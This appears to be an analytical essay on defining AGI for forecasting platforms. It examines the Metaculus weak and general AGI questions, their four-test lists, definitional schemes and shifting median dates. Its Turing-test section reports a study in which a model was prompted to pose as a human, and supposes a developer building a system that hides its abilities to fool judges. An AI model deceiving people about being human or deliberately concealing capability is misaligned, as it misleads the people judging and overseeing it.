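# Defining AGI for forecasting: breadth, adaptation to new tasks and long autonomous work as joint criteria

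## What a forecasting question about AGI has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a hypothetical AI system that could match people at nearly all mental work, unlike a chess or translation program, which can do only one job. Several AI companies have announced that they intend to build it, and governments, investors and researchers want to know when to expect it. But there is no agreed test for AGI, so two people can agree about everything a system can and cannot do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. A forecaster therefore first needs an operationalisation, which replaces the vague concept with conditions that an observer can check.

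### The parts of a question

Forecasting platforms use a fairly standard format for questions. On Metaculus, a site that collects and scores probability forecasts from thousands of people, a question starts from an event, such as a rocket launch or an AI system passing a list of tests. Written resolution criteria specify what counts as the event, which sources will be used to determine the outcome, and how awkward cases will be handled. A resolver then applies the criteria and declares the outcome. The resolver can be a person, a panel or a mechanical rule, but on Metaculus it is always the site's administrators. Nobody can make or revise a forecast after a stated closing date, and a separate date marks when the answer should be known.

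Forecasters answer "Will X happen before 1 January 2030?" with a single probability and "When will X happen?" with a distribution, meaning probabilities spread over a range of dates. If the range has an open end, they can also put probability after its last date, and the question can resolve as later than that date. Metaculus resolved one such question this way because SpaceX had not flown its Super Heavy booster by 29 March 2022, the last date in the range. The open end matters a great deal for AGI, because probability placed there covers both AGI arriving after the range and AGI never arriving.

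Metaculus likens resolution criteria to a legal contract, and its administrators follow the written text wherever they reasonably can. Vague wording is an obvious source of trouble, as in a 2016 bet about cultured meat on restaurant menus that Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what "regularly sell" meant or what counted as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to settle the dispute. Clear wording can also fail, as in the same piece's example of a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the question resolved as "no" because the criteria required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came.

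Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend checking whether a clairvoyant who could see the future would be able to say definitively if the event happened. The test comes from Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails it, and so does "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" "Will there be AGI by 2035?" also fails, because a clairvoyant who could see the whole of 2035 would still have to ask what "AGI" meant. The usual remedy is to replace the broad question with several specific ones.

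### What a median date means

People tend to reduce a distribution over AGI arrival dates to a single year. *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the mean does not work for this, because any probability that AGI never arrives makes the average arrival date infinite or undefined. A forecaster can average over only the outcomes in which AGI arrives, or can give the median, the date by which the probability of arrival reaches 50 percent. The post's author guesses that most people mean the median.

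A forecaster can give a median date for AGI even if she puts some probability on "never", but not if that probability is above 50 percent. Suppose she puts 30 percent on "never". Her cumulative probability, the chance that AGI exists by a given year, then climbs towards 70 percent, and her median is the year in which it crosses 50 percent. That year is fairly late, because AGI has come by then in about 71 percent (50 out of 70) of the scenarios in which it arrives. Her median conditional on arrival is the earlier year in which the curve crosses 35 percent. The two years could be decades apart if her distribution has a long tail, and in conversation she might call either one "my median".

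A median can also lie beyond the last date a forecast covers. In an older report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson set aside what AI research had achieved and reasoned from historical analogies. He put the probability of AGI by 2100 at around 20 percent, with a range from 5 to 35. That forecast is usable even though its central estimate gives no median year this century.

### From Gubrud to OpenAI's charter

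The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" seems to be in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud used the phrase for machines that match or exceed the brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". He did not require the machine to be conscious or to work like a brain. He focused on replacement because a system that could run a mine, fly an aeroplane or plan a battle would free a war economy from its dependence on people.

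The term came up a second time, apparently independently. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on broadly capable AI, and their colleague Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he did not love the name, partly because no real system will ever be totally general. But it caught on among researchers who felt that their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess.

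Machines stayed bad at handling objects, so common definitions of AGI narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes this change in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

The most widely quoted definition of AGI today is from OpenAI's April 2018 charter, which defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but doesn't define AGI.

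### Why the charter's sentence cannot settle a question

The charter's wording is fine as a statement of purpose, but it doesn't work as resolution criteria because "most" work can be measured in different ways. For example, in an economy of 100 workers, 40 might work at desks and earn 70 percent of all wages, while the other 60 build, clean and care for people. A system that did all the desk work and nothing else would do 70 percent of the work measured by pay, but only 40 percent measured by headcount. Counting tasks is no better, because the total depends on how finely the jobs are divided.

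What counts as "economically valuable work" also changes over time. Once a machine does a task for pennies, the market price of that task falls, and the work that still commands a high price is increasingly work machines cannot do. If a resolver weighs tasks by current prices, the criterion could become harder to meet as AI improves. Using 2018 prices would keep it fixed, but the charter doesn't say which prices to use or how to treat unpaid work such as raising children.

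OpenAI's charter contains something close to a forecasting question. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and gave as a typical trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Anyone estimating that chance would first have to decide what the charter means by "most" in its definition of AGI.

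Forecasters have tried to make the question more precise with numbers. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists past estimates by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, including his median for when "99% of currently fully remote jobs" will be automatable. That phrase specifies the share of jobs, limits them to jobs that exist at a given date and excludes physical work. Another entry in the list gives the same year, 2027, for a "50% chance of AGI", so a reader who sees only the year cannot tell which event it refers to. The threshold also has to be chosen carefully. *Best practices for question writing*, an online guide to technical forecasting questions, compares automating 100 percent of jobs with automating 99.999 percent. The two could happen at very different dates, because an odd occupation, such as the guide's example of underwater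 basket weaving, might remain unautomated for reasons nobody cares about.

### Breadth, adaptation and long autonomous work

More careful definitions tend to draw on three criteria. Breadth means that one system is competent in many domains, so it can draft a lease, check a structural calculation and explain a blood test. Adaptation means that it can learn a task that is new to it. For example, after reading the manual for a firm's in-house inventory program and practising for an hour, it can use the program without anyone retraining the model (changing its weights). Long autonomous work means that it can complete a large job alone. If someone asks it on Monday to move a small company's accounts to new software, it has finished by Friday and has found and fixed its own mistakes.

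METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, combines breadth with task length. It defines AGI as a system that automates nearly all non-physical work to an expert's standard, including complicated projects that last for months. *Artificial general intelligence*, from the engineers' association IEEE, emphasises adaptation. It treats generality as AGI's distinguishing property and defines it as the capacity to acquire new skills efficiently and carry knowledge between settings without task-specific retraining.

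Question writers combine the criteria because a system can meet any one of them without being AGI. ChatGPT and Gemini already had breadth in 2023, when researchers at Google DeepMind judged that they matched or slightly beat an unskilled person over a wide range of non-physical tasks. Some prominent computer scientists argued that language models already amounted to AGI, but the DeepMind group rated these systems "Emerging", one level above "No AI". A program that could learn any new board game from its rulebook, but do nothing else, would pass a test of adaptation alone. Protein-structure prediction, which IEEE classes as narrow AI, would pass a test of length alone if length is measured by how long a skilled person would need, because it can replace months of laboratory work.

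A system that meets one criterion may not meet the others. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that young children learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners, and that cognitive abilities can be in tension with each other. She thinks this applies to machines too. If she is right, forecasters cannot treat a strong result on new puzzles as a sign that AI will soon complete week-long projects.

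Requiring a single system to meet every criterion closes those loopholes, but it can also make the resolution date depend on something trivial. *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of a superhuman agent for the video game Angry Birds. The date depended mostly on whether anyone with money and skill would bother to enter the yearly competition, and hardly at all on how difficult the game was. Similarly, a question that requires four tests can remain unresolved because nobody runs one of them.

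*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), argues that forecasting platforms have to narrow AGI to something verifiable and that narrower targets are easier to hit, so platform dates are probably earlier than those from surveys with more expansive definitions. That seems right where the tests are a modest sample of what people mean by AGI, but it is less clear where one of the tests is obscure or unusually hard.

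### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues also separate three events that people conflate when they say "AGI arrives". The first is capability existence, when a system with the ability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment follows when widely used products and workflows incorporate that ability. Societal transformation begins when the effects become measurable at scale in productivity, employment or national security.

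The gaps between these can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after it first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming similar delays for AI, because software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own roll-out. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

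Existing definitions of AGI describe different stages. The charter defines it by capability. METR also lists a definition based on $100 billion in profits, which no system could meet without deployment. Another on its list is based on 10 percent world economic growth, which would require transformation. A question that mixes stages, for instance by asking about an ability but using only sales figures as proof, will resolve later than its title suggests.

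Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of the RAND study's text, while human researchers gave direction, checked facts and revised. The researchers report catching invented citations and misattributed quotations in the drafts. The reasoning behind the three-stage distinction holds up regardless of who drafted it, but the definitions need checking against their original sources. The summary defines high-level machine intelligence, a term from expert surveys, as machines outperforming humans at every task, while a later chapter uses a very different standard, machines able to carry out "most human professions" as well as a typical human.

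### The choices a definition has to make

Anyone writing a question about AGI has to choose the tasks first, and even careful proposals leave this open. According to Scientific American, the DeepMind levels didn't specify which tasks to include, how many tasks would separate a general system from a narrow one, or how to set the human benchmark. The question writer also has to choose that benchmark, and the options range widely, from an unskilled adult to the median employee, a domain expert or the best professional alive.

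A model usually runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools and memory and manages its context, so a question has to state whether the developers may build one specially for the test. It also has to state whether a person may give hints and how much the system may cost. Without a cost limit, a single extremely expensive demonstration would count. One example in *Best practices for question writing* allows a machine to cost up to 10,000 times as much as the employee it replaces, whereas the surveys' high-level machine intelligence has to be cheaper than the worker.

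The question writer also has to decide what evidence would show that a system has the ability. Exams made for people are convenient, but Mitchell objects that a high score doesn't distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly. Watching a system do a month of real work is far more convincing, but it takes the resolver far more effort. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, though it makes exceptions for important ones. This favours criteria that someone else has already measured and published, such as a benchmark score.

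## A fixed list of tests: the two Metaculus questions

Metaculus hosts two long-running questions about the arrival of AGI, and each replaces the concept with a list of four tests. A user called Anthony wrote *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), which opened on 18 January 2020. *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) opened on 23 August 2020. Each question resolves only when one system can pass all four tests on that question's list.

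The January question was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, and its early text used the four tests to define "an artificial general intelligence". The stated aim was to connect the definition to established benchmarks and set a somewhat lower bar than a separate Metaculus question about machines matching humans. Metaculus later changed the label to "weakly general AI" but kept the tests. The January question's text describes all four as easy for a typical college-educated person, whereas the August question includes tasks that "at least some humans" can complete.

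Both texts require a unified system, meaning one integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for instance, or to name the objects it sees while playing a game. This rules out four specialised programs that only share an interface.

A confident, credible statement from the developers that their system could pass all four tests is enough, so nobody has to run them. Even so, both questions were still open for forecasts on Metaculus in late October 2026.

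### The Turing tests

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to work out which is which. The test suits a question about general ability because the judge can ask about tax law, then about a joke, then teach a card game. A single test can therefore sample many abilities without anyone listing them in advance.

The weak question requires a system to "reliably pass" a test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest with a silver medal reserved for the first program to fool the judges in typed conversation. No program won the medal, and the contest last ran in 2019, shortly before the question opened. Someone would therefore have to stage a similar test, and the clause doesn't specify the length of the conversations, the number of judges or the share of judges the system must fool.

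The general question defines its test more exactly, though it still has no pass mark. The test lasts two hours, and participants can send images and audio files as well as text. The judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants and to expose the machine. One demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators think the test was well designed.

The best-known recent evidence is Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. Each judge held two typed conversations side by side for five minutes, one with a person and one with a model, and then picked which was the person. Random guessing would favour the model half the time, so the judges found GPT-4.5 more convincing than the real people it was up against. The researchers helped it with a prompt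 telling it to adopt a humanlike persona.

That is a pass of a short Turing test, but the general question's test is 24 times as long, includes pictures and sound, and has judges who are actively trying to identify the machine. In the same study, judges preferred ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to a real person 23 percent of the time. Either many of them weren't probing very hard or five minutes wasn't long enough. The pass is closer to what the weak question's clause requires, since the Loebner silver medal was also for typed chat. A resolver might accept it for that question, although the judges were undergraduates and paid online participants with no particular skill at identifying chatbots.

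The longer test is also difficult for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. If a judge asks how to make a chemical weapon, a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests is likely to give a stock refusal, while a person is likely to say something like "how should I know?" Answers that are too knowledgeable or too fast can also reveal the model. To pass, a developer would have to build a version that hides some of its abilities and drops its usual manners, and it is hard to see who would pay for that. This test could therefore delay the resolution of the general question for years after a system has the abilities the conversation is meant to test.

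### Winograd schemas and SAT papers

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that readers resolve by common sense. In "The shelf couldn't hold the piano because it was too heavy", "it" refers to the piano. If "weak" replaces "heavy", "it" refers to the shelf. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a program needs some knowledge of how shelves and pianos behave to tell which is meant.

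The weak question requires a score of 90 percent on a robust set of these problems, such as WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi et al., 2019), the paper that introduced the collection, reported that people scored 94 percent and the best programs between 59 and 79. Guessing scores 50, because each problem has two possible answers.

The clause was therefore demanding in January 2020, but it is a weaker test now. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a score of 87.5 percent for GPT-4, and models have improved greatly since then, so a flagship model of 2026 would probably pass. A pass would also be less informative, because WinoGrande has been online since 2019 and a model may well have seen the problems, or discussions of them, during training.

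The mathematics clause requires the system to match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT, an American college entrance exam. In 2016 that meant a score of 600 out of 800. The system must work only from images of the exam pages, so it has to read the diagrams and page layout too. GPT-4 had scored 700 by 2023, according to the same technical report, but that run did not fully follow the clause because OpenAI gave it the questions as text and added images only where a question needed them.

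Metaculus's early version of the clause also required that a system's training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, though the system could train on other mathematics problems. This limit remained after the question was renamed, and it appears under the "weakly general" label in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), a repost of the Metaculus text. A later version of the question omits it.

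The limit made the clause a test of whether a system could apply its mathematics to an exam it had hardly seen. Without it, a developer can train on every past paper. But the limit was nearly impossible to enforce, because language models are trained on huge amounts of web text that includes many SAT papers, and companies rarely disclose exactly what they trained on. The clause passes the test that Metaculus recommends to question writers, since a clairvoyant could say whether a model had seen nine papers or eleven, but a Metaculus administrator would have no way to find out.

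### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 Atari game in which an explorer moves through the connected rooms of a pyramid. AI researchers adopted it as a test because a player must make a long series of correct moves to score any points, so a program that learns by trial and error rarely has a success to learn from. The weak question requires a system to learn the game from the screen and the standard controls, and to explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

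The cap on practice makes this hard. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours of play is about 21.6 million frames, and the programs that explored the game successfully around 2020 typically trained on billions. The clause excludes methods that work only through vast repetition. It is the only clause in either question that directly limits how much practice a system may have at a new task.

Some people regard the game as the only thing keeping the weak question open. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a post on a personal website about OpenAI's computer-using agent Operator, describes the question as "resolved in spirit" since 2020. It bases this mainly on two systems from that year, the language model GPT-3 and DeepMind's Agent57, which beat a human benchmark on 57 Atari games. That conclusion seems premature, because GPT-3 couldn't see a screen, Agent57 couldn't hold a conversation,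 and the question requires a unified system precisely so that people can't combine the achievements of separate programs. The post has a stronger case for singling out the game, since the other three tests resemble things that chatbots do routinely.

General-purpose models have since finished much larger games. In September 2026, an enthusiast had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, complete the 3D puzzle game Portal. The game stayed paused while the model chose its inputs and then ran them, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. The run took about 24 hours and 3,336 tool calls (requests from the model to outside software), and the enthusiast didn't regard it as a benchmark. Pausing might be acceptable under the Montezuma clause, which counts the equivalent of real-time play. But the clause allows only visual input, and the model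 also received the player's position as data.

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes a more ambitious run. Four agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon model were given a single goal in a newly generated Minecraft world: defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. They succeeded in 27 hours and 14 minutes, after dying 605 times. They controlled their players by writing 2,783 programs for Mineflayer, an open-source code library for Minecraft bots, instead of using standard controls. The run might not meet the time limit either, because it comes to about 109 hours of play if a resolver counts the practice of all four agents.

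Together, the two runs suggest that a current model could probably explore the 24 rooms within the limit if somebody set up the attempt properly, though neither run was the test described in the clause. It is less clear that this would count as learning the game, because maps and walkthroughs of Montezuma's Revenge are easy to find online, and a language model may start with knowledge that the Atari programs of 2020 had to discover. The clause limits hours of play but not prior reading, so a success that relied on a remembered map would probably be valid. It would still be weaker evidence of fast learning than the same result would have been in 2020.

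### The model car

The general question has a physical task in place of the video game. The system must autonomously follow human-readable instructions to assemble a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4, a 1979 Formula One car, or something equivalent. Since the question is about software, the developers may attach the system to any suitable robot arms, and a single satisfactory assembly is enough.

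The question links to assembly guides from De Agostini, a publisher of such kits. Building a large model is a reasonable test because a system needs dexterity and must also read instructions, see what it is doing and correct its own mistakes. It has to match a drawing to a small part, hold the part at the right angle, drive a screw without stripping it, and notice when a panel from an earlier step is in the way.

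The clause makes the general question stricter than most current definitions of AGI, which cover only cognitive tasks. A system that could do every desk job but couldn't control a robot hand would be AGI under METR's definition but not under Metaculus's general question. Forecasters who expect robotics to lag behind software should therefore give a later date for this question than for AGI as most people now use the term.

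But the clause is quite lenient about training. The kit doesn't have to be new to the system, so a developer could train a robot on thousands of attempts at this one car and film the attempt that worked. People could also disagree about whether a flat-pack wardrobe is "equivalent", since it comes with instructions and screws too but has fewer and far larger parts. A video of a robot fastening one component would clearly not qualify, nor would a complete build in which a person controlled the arms remotely.

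### The MMLU and APPS thresholds

The general question's two remaining clauses are written tests. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The system must average 90 percent accuracy across the subjects. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the set in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). The largest GPT-3 model scored 44 percent, and they estimated that experts would score about 90. That estimate assumes a specialist for each subject. Probably no single person could average 90 percent across all 57, although Metaculus describes its tests as completable by at least some humans.

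An older version of the clause required at least 75 percent in every subject as well as the 90 percent mean. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a mirror of the Metaculus question on a play-money prediction market, still has the older wording. A copy of the Metaculus page in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* shows that Metaculus had removed the minimum by March 2026.

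Without the minimum for each subject, a system that scores only 40 percent in one subject can still reach a mean of 90 if it averages about 91 in the other 56. It would have failed under the older wording. Dropping the minimum looks like a step backwards for a question about general ability, because a system with a bad gap in one field isn't general.

There was a good practical case for dropping it, though, whatever Metaculus's actual reason was. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) reported errors in 57 percent of the virology questions it sampled from the benchmark. A system with perfect knowledge of virology could have scored below 75 percent, and the Metaculus question might then have stayed open because of a faulty answer key.

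Developers have reported scores above the remaining threshold. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* (2025), for example, gives 90.2 percent. Metaculus specifies the mean across subjects, which can differ from the share of all questions answered correctly because the subjects vary greatly in size. Professional law alone supplies over 1,500 of the roughly 14,000 test questions. A score of 90.2 is close enough to the threshold that this difference could decide whether the system passes. More recent models exceed the threshold by a wider margin.

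APPS is a collection of 10,000 programming problems at three levels, and the clause requires at least 90 percent accuracy on the middle level, "interview". It counts only the system's first program for each problem, not the best of several. A program must pass all of a problem's test cases, so one that passes 20 out of 21 scores nothing. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues reported in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) that the model GPT-Neo passed about 20 percent of the test cases on the introductory problems, the easiest level.

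Coding models have improved greatly since GPT-Neo, but that alone doesn't show that one meets the clause. A model can score a strict 90 percent only if at least 90 percent of the problems have sound test cases. Developers now tend to advertise their results on newer coding tests, so there may also be no suitable score unless someone runs an old one.

The question that opened in August 2020 can't have included all of these clauses. Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU the following month and APPS in May 2021, and the text describes the model car as "circa-2021". Metaculus almost certainly added or rewrote much of the list after people had started forecasting.

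### Passing the tests without being general

Both questions allow a developer to train a system specially for the tests, and this is critics' main objection. Someone could fine-tune an existing language model, or train it further, on SAT papers, Winograd schemas and hours of Montezuma's Revenge. The same weights would handle every task, so the result would not be a bundle of sub-systems. It could also explain its mathematics and describe the screen during play, which are the examples Metaculus gives of being unified. Yet it might be no better than before at anything else, or even worse, because fine-tuning on a few tasks can damage a model's other abilities.

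Defenders of the questions answer that a single system must pass all four tests, which differ so much that any system able to pass them would also be good at many other things. They can add that the fine-tuned hybrid is hypothetical, and that developers have little reason to build one just to resolve a forecasting question.

The critics are right about the wording, but how much that matters depends mostly on the Turing test. A developer knows in advance what the exams, the game and the car kit involve and can prepare a system for them. A judge's questions are much harder to prepare for. In two hours a judge can send a photograph of a rash, invent a board game and play it, or ask for help with a family quarrel and return to it an hour later. A system prepared only for the other tests would soon struggle. The Turing test therefore gives the general question most of its generality, and how well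 it does so depends on the judges. Such a system would have a better chance on the weak question, because its Loebner-type test could be short and undemanding.

Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will resolve according to whether its creator is comfortable using the word AGI for the system that settles Metaculus's general question. The creator worries that a rigid model, unable to create truly novel capabilities for itself, might qualify. In April 2026 the market gave a 76 percent chance that the question is too weak. Very little play money was behind that number, so it shows that the doubt exists but is only weak evidence that the doubt is justified.

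Both lists cover breadth fairly well but are much weaker on adaptation and long autonomous work. Only the weak question limits how much a system can practice a new task, so it is stricter on this point than the general question. The general question's car kit requires the system to follow instructions, but the system may have built the same kit many times before. Neither list includes anything like a month-long project at a company. A system that loses track of a large piece of work after a day could therefore pass all eight tests, though it would not replace many office workers. The general question could also stay open after a system had replaced millions of them, if that system could not build the model car.

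### How the medians have moved

Metaculus combines people's forecasts on each question and publishes a median date. In early 2020 the weak question's median was around 2051. It later moved to January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Dated copies of the forecasts since late 2024 show that both medians moved later, then sharply earlier in the second half of 2026.

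| Copy | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, December 2024 | December 2026 | |
| Metaculus, February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2025 | May 2027 | |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | April 2027 | |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Longterm Wiki, March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
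| Metaculus, October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between December 2024 and July 2026, the weak question's median moved 20 months later while 19 months passed, so the forecast date for weakly general AI stayed about two years away. The median can move later even if forecasters haven't become more pessimistic about AI, because each month without a resolution removes some probability from the nearest dates. The median then drifts later unless news of progress offsets this.

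In the three months to late October 2026, the weak median moved almost a year earlier, to 3 September 2027, and the general median moved about two years earlier, to 8 November 2030. The release of GPT-6 Astra during those months may well be part of the reason, but we can't tell from the medians alone what changed forecasters' minds. Forecasters also agree more than they did. In June, the middle half of the probability on the general question ran from March 2029 to June 2041, a span of about 12 years. By October, it ran from March 2028 to October 2036, a span of about eight and a half years.

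In the weak question's October forecast, a quarter of the probability was on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some of this must come from people who haven't updated their forecasts. But forecasting a past date can also be sensible, because Metaculus dates the resolution to the first public description of the qualifying system, even if the ruling comes much later. A forecaster who thinks an existing model could already pass all four tests should put some probability on the day its developer announced it.

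Metaculus forecasters put very little probability on AGI never arriving. They put 2.3 percent on dates after 2200 for the weak question in August 2025, and 1.7 percent beyond the end of the range for the general question in February 2025. For both questions, the plain median is therefore almost the same as the median conditional on arrival.

The changes in wording are a bigger problem for anyone who reads these medians as a single series. Both questions were made easier, the weak one by removing the limit on SAT papers and the general one by removing the minimum for each MMLU subject. Early and recent forecasts under the same title may therefore be about different events, and some of the change between them may come from the edits.

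It is also unclear how many forecasters apply the criteria. Someone who sees "general AI system" in the title may enter a date for AGI as they understand it, and the press encourages this reading. The Decoder's headline, for example, presented the weak question as a prediction of "human-like AI". A forecaster who follows the text strictly would have to consider different things, such as whether anyone will stage a Loebner-style contest or have a language model play an Atari game for 100 hours.

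## Breadth: which domains, at what level, compared with whom

The two Metaculus questions measure breadth indirectly, through a handful of tests. Other definitions state the required breadth explicitly, but differ in which domains count, how well the system must do in them, which people it must match, and how the results combine into a yes-or-no answer.

### Three definitions

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI in *Position* and rated the chatbots of 2023 as "Emerging". The higher levels are defined by comparison with skilled adults. A Competent system performs at or above the 50th percentile, an Expert system the 90th and an Exceptional system the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. A system counts as Competent AGI if it reaches the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to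 ask for help. Morris and colleagues think this level best fits what most people have meant by AGI, but they place the OpenAI charter's definition two levels higher, at Exceptional.

The word "most" is the weak point for a forecaster, because the scheme does not list the tasks or set the share a system must pass. Morris and colleagues expect that share to be very high but probably not 100%. Because nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do, they proposed a living benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. That is reasonable for research, but a forecaster would have to predict which tasks testers will add as well as what AI will be able to do.

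*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". It draws on psychology to divide this standard into ten mental abilities, each worth up to 10 points, and treats a total of 100 as AGI.

The third definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, successful forecasters and the public. Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel's eighth wave, for which the organisers defined AGI by occupation. In every primarily non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Its running cost must also stay under a cap. The panellists forecast when most of them would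 agree that such a system exists.

| | Morris and colleagues, Competent level | Hendrycks and colleagues | Forecasting Research, LEAP wave 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | Cognitive tasks, with no fixed list | Ten mental abilities | Every primarily non-physical occupation |
| Level | 50th percentile | Mastery of the tested tasks | Above the 90th percentile |
| Compared with | Adults who have the skill | A well-educated adult | Professionals, as they performed in 2025 |
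| Scoring rule | "Most" tasks | Points added up to 100 | 90 percent of tasks in every occupation |

The three definitions could classify the same system differently. Suppose a system writes, codes and gives advice as well as the average professional, but remembers nothing from one day to the next. It might well count as Competent AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues would give it at most 90 points, and it would fall far short of LEAP's definition, which requires better than average work in every occupation.

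### How the ten-ability score works

For over a century, psychologists have given people batteries of mental tests and looked at which scores rise and fall together. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the framework behind most modern IQ tests, arranges the results in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

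Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from this theory and divided the 10 points for each among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction (working out the rule behind a pattern), two each for deduction and for understanding what other people believe, and one each for planning and for inferring an unstated rule from feedback. A sample planning task asks for a 14-day trip to three cities, given which pairs have direct flights and when the traveller has to meet a friend. A grader tests the system on tasks of each kind and decides how many points it has earned.

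They published scores for two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
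| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Forecasters should ask when each missing ability will arrive, because the total score is a poor guide to this. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, so a straight line through the two scores would reach 100 in early 2029. But 23 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacks are in storing memories, retrieving them accurately and speed, where it did no better than GPT-4. Most of its gains came from mathematics, reasoning, sight and hearing, and it can gain no more points in mathematics.

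No official score for a later model seems to exist. Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only these two models in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which borrows their framework, uses their original scores. The 57 is therefore out of date as an estimate of what AI can do. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) cites a score of 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar environments whose goals the system has to work out. That is close to the kind of reasoning on which GPT-5 lost points, so Astra would probably score higher on that part of the battery. Its total score is unknown until someone tests it on the whole battery.

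### What an average hides

Adding up ten equally weighted scores is equivalent to averaging them. This is a form of compensatory scoring, because strength in one ability offsets weakness in another. A system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in the tenth averages 90 percent, while scoring it by its weakest ability would give it 0. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a nearly identical case, a system that scores 90 percent overall and zero for long-term memory storage. They accept that its amnesia would impair it badly and recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

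A question that requires all 100 points avoids this problem because a system has to pass everything, but a trivial failure can then block resolution. The battery gives one point for moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately, with drawing circles as the sample task, and one point for planning. Clumsiness with a mouse would therefore rule out AGI at a threshold of 100, but lowering the threshold to 95 could let a system pass without being able to plan at all. Hendrycks and colleagues rightly say that other weights would be reasonable, but an average can hide a weakness whatever the weights are.

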